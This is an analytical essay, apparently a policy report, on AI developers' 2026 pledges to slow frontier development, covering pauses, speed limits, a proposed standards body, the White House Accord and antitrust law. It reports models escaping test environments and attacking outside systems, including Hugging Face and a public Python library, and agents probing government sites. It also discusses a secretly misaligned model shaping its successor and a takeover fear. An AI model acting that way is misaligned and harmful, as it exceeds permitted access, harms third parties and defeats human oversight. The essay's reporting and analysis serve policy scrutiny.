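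Some developers now want more of their own practices made compulsory for everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and to improve their security throughout development. Anthropic's policy similarly argues that having outside bodies oversee every relevant developer is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice. A rule that binds all developers would remove the main excuse for a competitor clause. A monitoring rule would also require little change from OpenAI, which already does this monitoring, while a rival that doesn't would have to catch up.

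## Offers to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's rewritten policy promises a delay mainly when Anthropic is ahead or its rivals are careful. OpenAI's *Charter* of April 2018 made nearly the reverse promise. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it worried that work on such AI would end in a race with no time for precautions.

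Whatever its formal status, the promise has had no visible effect on what OpenAI does. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify, and it has never acted on the promise. By 2026 there was at least a case for applying it to Anthropic, which *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described as "currently winning that AI race", but OpenAI kept competing. The offers developers made in 2026 differ from the promise because they ask everyone to slow down together rather than asking one developer to step aside.

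### From a conditional pause to a slower pace

In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed a pause on the condition that other developers paused too. Such promises can all be sincere and still not produce a pause, because if each company waits for the others to stop first, none of them will stop. They need a common date and a way to check on one another, or one of them has to stop first. Stopping first need not be very dangerous, since a company could stop for two weeks and start again if nobody followed.

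In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, a smaller request than asking their employers to do it.

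That summer several models under test got into real systems outside their test environments, which explains much of the alarm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems after a misconfiguration connected their tests to the internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (also mentioned in Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026).

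Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet. His other reason for slowing down was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

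Amodei proposed three steps, and the conditions attached to them matter more than the headline:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This requires the other companies and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, government support.
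3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace but committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders monitor it. He wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Within hours, his rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all posted that they saw a need for a slower pace, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands, and said that pacing did not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. None of the three said how much slower he wanted to go.

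On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models.

Amodei's second and third steps require the American government's help, but the government was much less keen. That same week President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

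### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published more definite proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly more powerful model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

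Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without a law. For its next model, it had postponed the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, and it would also try a 14-day waiting period.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait Amodei has adopted is hopelessly short. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would make a difference. By Amodei's own standard, then, the longer wait might be enough, but the 14-day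 wait is not.

Even 84 days is probably too generous, because Anthropic can go on using its previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster than the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait costs them 2.8 days. A wait of 90 days would cost 18. The delay gets longer as the new model's advantage grows, but it equals the full 14 days only if no useful research can happen without the new model. (The 25% is invented.)

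Besides slowing research, a two-week wait gives testers some chance to notice that a model is secretly misaligned before it starts influencing its successor's training, where it could do the most damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

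Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on capability instead of time. Developers would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control.

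A limit on capability needs a measure of it, and they suggested *perplexity*, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words (or parts of words) in the text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each one, given the ones before it. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4.

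A developer can calculate perplexity early, with little compute, before turning a model into a product. The measure also fits OpenAI's wish to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, since Pachocki and colleagues had found that models get better at reasoning without text as they get better at predicting it. But two developers' scores are comparable only if both use the same text and count its units the same way, and a developer could cheat by training on that text. Later training can also make a model much better at using tools or planning without making it better at predicting text.

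Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. A developer can therefore endorse OpenAI's proposal today without giving anything up. Amodei's proposal is more specific, since it states how long the waiting period would last.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic actually stopped

OpenAI has paused twice. The first pause lasted two weeks and came after the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company was also shifting resources to safety. Condon connects the second pause, in September, with the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes it to a research model that used a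 configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI later gave the same explanation. At the time of the pause, OpenAI said that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is believable, since idle processors are expensive and researchers lose time, but OpenAI has not published an estimate. Both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own security, so a company with no rivals might have done the same.

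Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they include several senior leaders. The Straits Times adds that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Taking good people off the work that makes a company competitive puts it at a disadvantage, and a company can't easily fake such a move for long through press releases.

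Anthropic's shares rose by 7% to 8% on the morning of the announcement, after falling below their offering price of $83 the week before. Investors may have taken the news as a sign of confidence, or they may have been responding to something else, such as rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. In either case, this first test contradicted the widespread assumption that shareholders would punish any delay. The delay was only six weeks, though, and customers could still buy every current model.

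As of 5 December, no rival has publicly matched Anthropic's delay, and Anthropic announced no pause while OpenAI's training was suspended in September. Each company slowed down briefly, at a different time and for its own reasons, so neither was reciprocating the other. The slowdowns still count against the pure version of the claim.

### Releases and spending

If developers had slowed down after September, the gaps between their models might have grown. The dates so far are these:

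| Company | Model | Date in 2026 | Weeks since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 7 April | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 22 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | late April | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July (limited from 26 June) | about 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September | 8 to 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | by early December | under 14 |
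| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (restricted) | 21 July | |
| Google | Gemini 4 | by early December | under 20 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (open-weight) | August | |
| xAI | Grok 4.8 | unreleased on 10 November | |

Anthropic's gap appears to have more than doubled, but the company also released Claude Opus 5.5 between the two Fable models. OpenAI's pace has hardly changed. Google, Meta and xAI have too few comparable releases to judge. The table shows no sign of a general slowdown after September, although three months is a short time to look for one.

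Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*) and went public later that month. On 30 November it revealed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing is relevant because a company gives up less by pausing just after it launches its best model than just before.

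Musk's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with his words. In September he agreed that AI should develop more slowly. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5 but predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK (November 2026). These positions can be consistent, since someone can want the whole field to slow down and still try to win until it does.

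Spending plans point towards faster development. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. None of the four companies is planning as if it expected a long pause, though the sums don't prove that they intend to race, since much of this capacity will serve customers and some could go to safety research.

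### Whether outsiders could see a slowdown

Release dates are a poor measure of the pace of development. A model released in November began training months earlier, so a delay to a training run in January 2027 will affect release dates only later that year. A developer can also withhold a finished model from customers while its researchers use it to build the next one, which would slow sales without slowing research.

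Extra computing power can cancel a delay. Suppose a training run would take 18 weeks on 100,000 processors. If the developer starts six weeks late but uses 150,000 processors, the run takes 12 weeks and ends on the original date. This assumes that the extra processors speed up the work in proportion, which is optimistic. Anthropic is adding capacity quickly, so a run it starts late may still finish on schedule.

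A real slowdown would show up in how fast the best models improve from one quarter to the next on tests that developers can't easily train for. Outsiders can measure this, but only after a delay. The causes would be visible earlier inside the company, in the size of training runs, the share of computing power used for capability research, and how soon researchers start using each new model. Outsiders can't see these unless the company gives them access.

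OpenAI's September pause illustrates the problem. Radar Digital's dates imply that the pause began around 20 September, five days before the announcement, although Condon dates the decision to the 25th. Training resumed on 1 October, but the press did not report this until 24 October, so for about three weeks people outside the company could easily have believed that training was still paused.

This is why Amodei made embedded evaluators his first step, and Anthropic seems to be keeping that promise. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding was unflattering to a company that had just asked everyone to slow down, and without METR, the public would have had no outside estimate of the speedup. METR's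 staff could also check whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait, but can't enforce it.

### Critics who think the companies want too much power

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that suit it, often ones that newcomers can't afford to follow. Audits and embedded evaluators would be a small expense for Anthropic and a much larger one for a start-up. A speed limit could also benefit the leading developer by preserving its lead.

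Karpf has a similar suspicion, though he is on the opposite side politically. He wants regulation and agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei made his proposal when Anthropic was ahead, profitable and preparing to sell shares.

Some details of the plan fit the charge of regulatory capture poorly. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei opposes both in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writing that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic's delay doesn't fit the charge either, because a company that slows down alone loses some of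 its lead. Sacks and Karpf are still right that a rule binding everyone would hurt the leader least, and it would be wise for someone else to write it.

### Critics who think the companies are doing too little

Other critics believe that Amodei is sincere but that what he proposes is far from enough. Häggström compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. When he first used the comparison in September, he took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he thought 85 km/h was closer.

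Amodei answers that a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He defends the company's place at the front as a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because candidates and customers reward them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

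Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but thinks its drawbacks are too great. He argues that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, and that both races draw in its competitors. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". They disagree about the size of the two effects, and nobody has measured either. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for Amodei's view, but several developers later weakened theirs, which is evidence for Mowshowitz's.

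Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned a few days before Amodei's September essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

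By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). Its two pauses partly support the claim that it slows down, but both came after something had gone wrong, and they don't address Robinson's complaint about culture.

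On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that skilled researchers are scarce, so losing many of them would hurt a company, and that their presence lends it credibility it may not deserve. But the people most willing to leave over safety are also the most likely to object from inside. The more than 1,100 employees who signed the July letter could embarrass their employers because they still worked for them. If they all resigned, their replacements would probably worry less about safety.

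Resignation can still be effective when it is public and other staff might follow. Isaac notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after Coxon left. Amodei doesn't give the resignation as a reason, and a 3,800-word essay may well have been in progress already. But Anthropic depends heavily on people who joined because of its reputation for safety, and they are harder to replace than a customer. They may have more power than any rival to hold the company to its promises.

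## The planned standards body, the White House Accord and antitrust law

Employees can press their company to keep its promises, but they have no leverage over its rivals. A shared standards body might have some, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of the second half of 2026 planning one. In September, six companies also signed safety promises at the White House. Both arrangements must comply with American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, even with good intentions.

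### From the G7 summit to a private plan

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders at Évian in France. Amodei asked the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body, and Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the offer, provided that civil society helped to write the standards and someone enforced them. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries follow those standards because the task force blacklists the ones that don't.

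Four weeks later, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Developers would at first voluntarily share their best models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological dangers and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted a majority of the body's board to be independent and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year.

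His competitors praised the plan, which is unusual in itself. Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk called it a good starting point, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". But they did not agree on who should have the last word, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* explains. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, like the one that regulates aircraft. Altman preferred an international forum that certifies countries and companies, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yoshua Bengio could see the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

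For a while, the government seemed likely to provide the oversight. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would have overseen the new body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

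The three companies went ahead without it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people to run it. As of 5 December there is no public sign that it has opened, chosen a chief executive or published any rules.

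### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from Congress. A 1938 law allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. Federal law now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

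This supervision is partly why the arrangement is lawful. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't use government power on its own authority.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody |
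| Who approves its rules | The SEC | The body itself |
| What it can inspect | Any records it demands from members | Whatever the companies agree to show |
| How it can punish | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Undecided |
| Where a company can appeal | The SEC, then the courts | Undecided |

Even with these powers, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. Kahn cites a consulting firm's study of a rule that lets FINRA label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" to warn investors. FINRA gave no brokerage the label in the first year, although the consultants thought at least 13 deserved it. A former FINRA head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules.

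The Standards Authority would start with much less power to enforce its decisions. If it failed a model, the developer could release it anyway or leave the organisation. The verdict could still have force, but only if others acted on it, for example if insurers charged more to cover a failed model or large customers refused to buy one.

### What the body would do, and for whom

Stan reports that the body would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide what outside auditors must do to be certified. Each of these would fill a gap in developers' current practice. Common tests, for instance, would let outsiders compare the companies' figures on monitorability, which now rest on different definitions. Certification would make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor who is sure to be lenient.

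In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examine the weak points of a FINRA for AI. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. They compare developers who pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. And evaluators currently see only what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time.

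Their remedies would take some control away from the companies. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Each company would commit to funding and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. That access would include models the company uses only internally. They also propose a more modest form of certification than a pass mark, covering a developer's procedures and monitoring, because a test of one model on one day soon goes out of date.

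Only three companies are planning the body, and Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral are not among them. The group is narrower than the existing Frontier Model Forum, which includes Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Others may join later, but the founders will have written the first rules by then, which matters most for developers of open-weight models. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on serious flaws found after release. Google can fix such flaws by changing the model on its own servers, but Meta can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

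### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September, less than a week after The Information's report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, usually called the Accord. (Later statements list xAI's parent, SpaceX, instead.) It has four points, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes as layers:

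1. **Controls** that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. **Internal monitoring** by staff with enough authority to keep models from breaking into computer systems.
3. **Independent audits** by outsiders.
4. **Board oversight** by an independent committee that reviews the company's progress.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg said it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the agreement as a path to self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

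The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit had not begun.

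None of the four points calls for a company to delay a model or lets anyone else stop one. The first deadlines require little that is new from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators. They require more from xAI, which received an F for its safety practices in July. xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, the rivals' own association, for more than three years, but the White House brought it into the accord.

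That makes the Accord better evidence for the state-backed version of the claim than for cooperation among rivals. The companies made their promises because the government gathered them in one room, and it had shown in June that it could take a model off the market overnight. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei over the Pentagon's contract, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines. A company in that position may feel pressure to make a nominally voluntary promise. But this state backing is weak, because Trump did not assure signatories that if they spent money on safety, their competitors would too.

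The Standards Authority is more interesting evidence, because its founders asked for a government overseer, failed to get one, and carried on. People who believed that rules are useless without a sovereign would have had little reason to continue. But the founders had a selfish reason to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. An industry with a working standards body can argue that it doesn't need a regulator, or at least influence the standards a regulator adopts. The founders have also given up very little so far, since the body has not yet opened or failed anyone's model.

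Rivals now sign broad promises readily, and the number of such documents shows that signing requires little of them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia endorsed ten principles for "responsible development" that a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

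### When an agreement to delay is a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal regardless of the justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to the product or the market. Courts usually judge joint technical standards by this rule.

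Delaying a product limits output and can cost customers a lot of money. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, have a combined 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month each, and Alder's next model would start a price war that lowers the price to $15. If the two companies agree to postpone their launches by six weeks, their customers pay about $350 million more than they otherwise would. Alder and Birch collect that money even if they were thinking only of safety, and a court can't easily tell whether safety or profit motivated the agreement.

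The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on the details of the agreement. If Alder warns Birch about a flaw, hardly anyone would object. If both adopt the same safety test and each decides for itself what to do about the results, the rule of reason probably protects them. If they promise each other not to release a model that fails, the agreement is harder to defend, though a published test, an independent examiner and a narrow definition of the danger would all help. If they simply agree that neither will launch before March, they have restricted output, and citing safety will probably not protect them.

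In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Competitors may defend a standard by arguing that it makes their products better, but not by arguing that competition is dangerous. This is a problem for AI developers because the main argument for slowing down together is that competition makes them careless.

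Antitrust law still allows developers to delay in two ways. A company may delay on its own, as Anthropic did in November, because acting alone involves no agreement with competitors. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, since the courts protect joint lobbying even when it would hurt other companies. If Congress then orders a delay, the companies can comply without having made an agreement with one another. Antitrust law thus gives developers a practical reason to ask the government to impose a joint delay, the kind of restraint they most need from one another.

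Offers to pause if others pause fall in between. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had proposed ending a price war on a call with investors. The company's competitor never accepted. A public essay about catastrophic risk is very different from that call, but a careful lawyer would still prefer that a chief executive not name the date and length of a pause for rivals to match.

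Dropping federal oversight also increased the antitrust risk of the most ambitious part of Hassabis's plan, a coordinated slowdown. The Supreme Court has blocked antitrust suits over some conduct that the SEC actively supervises, most recently in 2007. A private Standards Authority would not have that protection if it coordinated a slowdown.

### Guidance or an exemption

Sharing information is legally much safer than delaying products. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that the law should not stop companies from exchanging genuine information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually technical, like the signature of malicious software, and reveals nothing about prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by removing antitrust liability for sharing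 cyber threat information, but ArcaMax reports that Congress has struggled to agree on a long-term renewal.

A warning about a jailbreak fits the 2014 statement well, but a warning about an unreleased model's abilities fits less well because it reveals some of the sender's plans. The statement also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left lawyers with less guidance.

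On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information and help one another against risks such as theft, distillation and the use of American models as weapons. The senators say the existing law on cyber threats has no equivalent for AI risks, according to Capitol Releases' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office.

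The protection would work as a defence in court. According to PolicyRisk, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security, and the Attorney General could still ask a judge to stop the conduct. A related amendment by Representative Bob Latta would explicitly cover strategies to reduce security risks "via delaying", according to the text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. But the sponsors emphasise risks from foreign adversaries, so a developer that wanted to wait because its own model might be misaligned would have to persuade a court that this, too, was a security risk.

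Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* shows no recorded Senate action on the separate bill since its introduction.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big developers' request for an exemption "a ruse". The charge fits OpenAI badly, because OpenAI holds that no exemption is needed. Amodei, however, wrote in September that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without the government's help. Both can be right if they mean different kinds of coordination, since a shared test needs much less legal protection than a shared delay.

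The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists in November, and most held views closer to OpenAI's. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a plan. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought agencies lacked the authority and expertise to trade off competition against safety. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, and another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly.

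Their preference for guidance makes sense for shared tests and warnings, where the law is already fairly permissive. Guidance helps less with an agreed pause. A letter from the Justice Department would make a prosecution unlikely, but a customer or a smaller competitor could still sue, and the court would not have to agree with the letter.

### Whether common rules shut out smaller companies

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over "who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

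Common rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of following them is fixed. Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A 30-day wait before release also hurts a small company more if it has only one product to sell. (The figures are invented.)

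Hassabis replies that only models that reach certain benchmark scores would count as frontier models, and everything else, including most work by start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Any organisation could join the top group by building a good enough model. This answers the objection for a company that, say, adapts existing models for hospitals, but it is less reassuring for one that hopes to overtake Google. The rules would start to apply to that company just as it became a serious competitor, and a body founded by its competitors would set the threshold.

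The same threshold would apply to open-weight models. Their developers can object that rules written by companies that sell closed models will suit closed models. But testing before release matters most for dangerous open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Exempting open models would remove the unfairness, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of the tests.

Whether the rules exclude rivals will probably depend on who votes. In the 1980s American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this scheme, although the steel makers had broken none of the association's rules. In 1963 it had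 ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut off a Texas dealer's telephone lines without telling him why.

These cases give Cohere and others some protection, since they could sue if the Standards Authority had no good reason for refusing to certify a model. American law also treats standards bodies more leniently if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Three competitors meeting in private would struggle to qualify, but a body with an independent majority, published tests and seats for smaller developers might. The founders would have to give up some control over the standards for the body to qualify.
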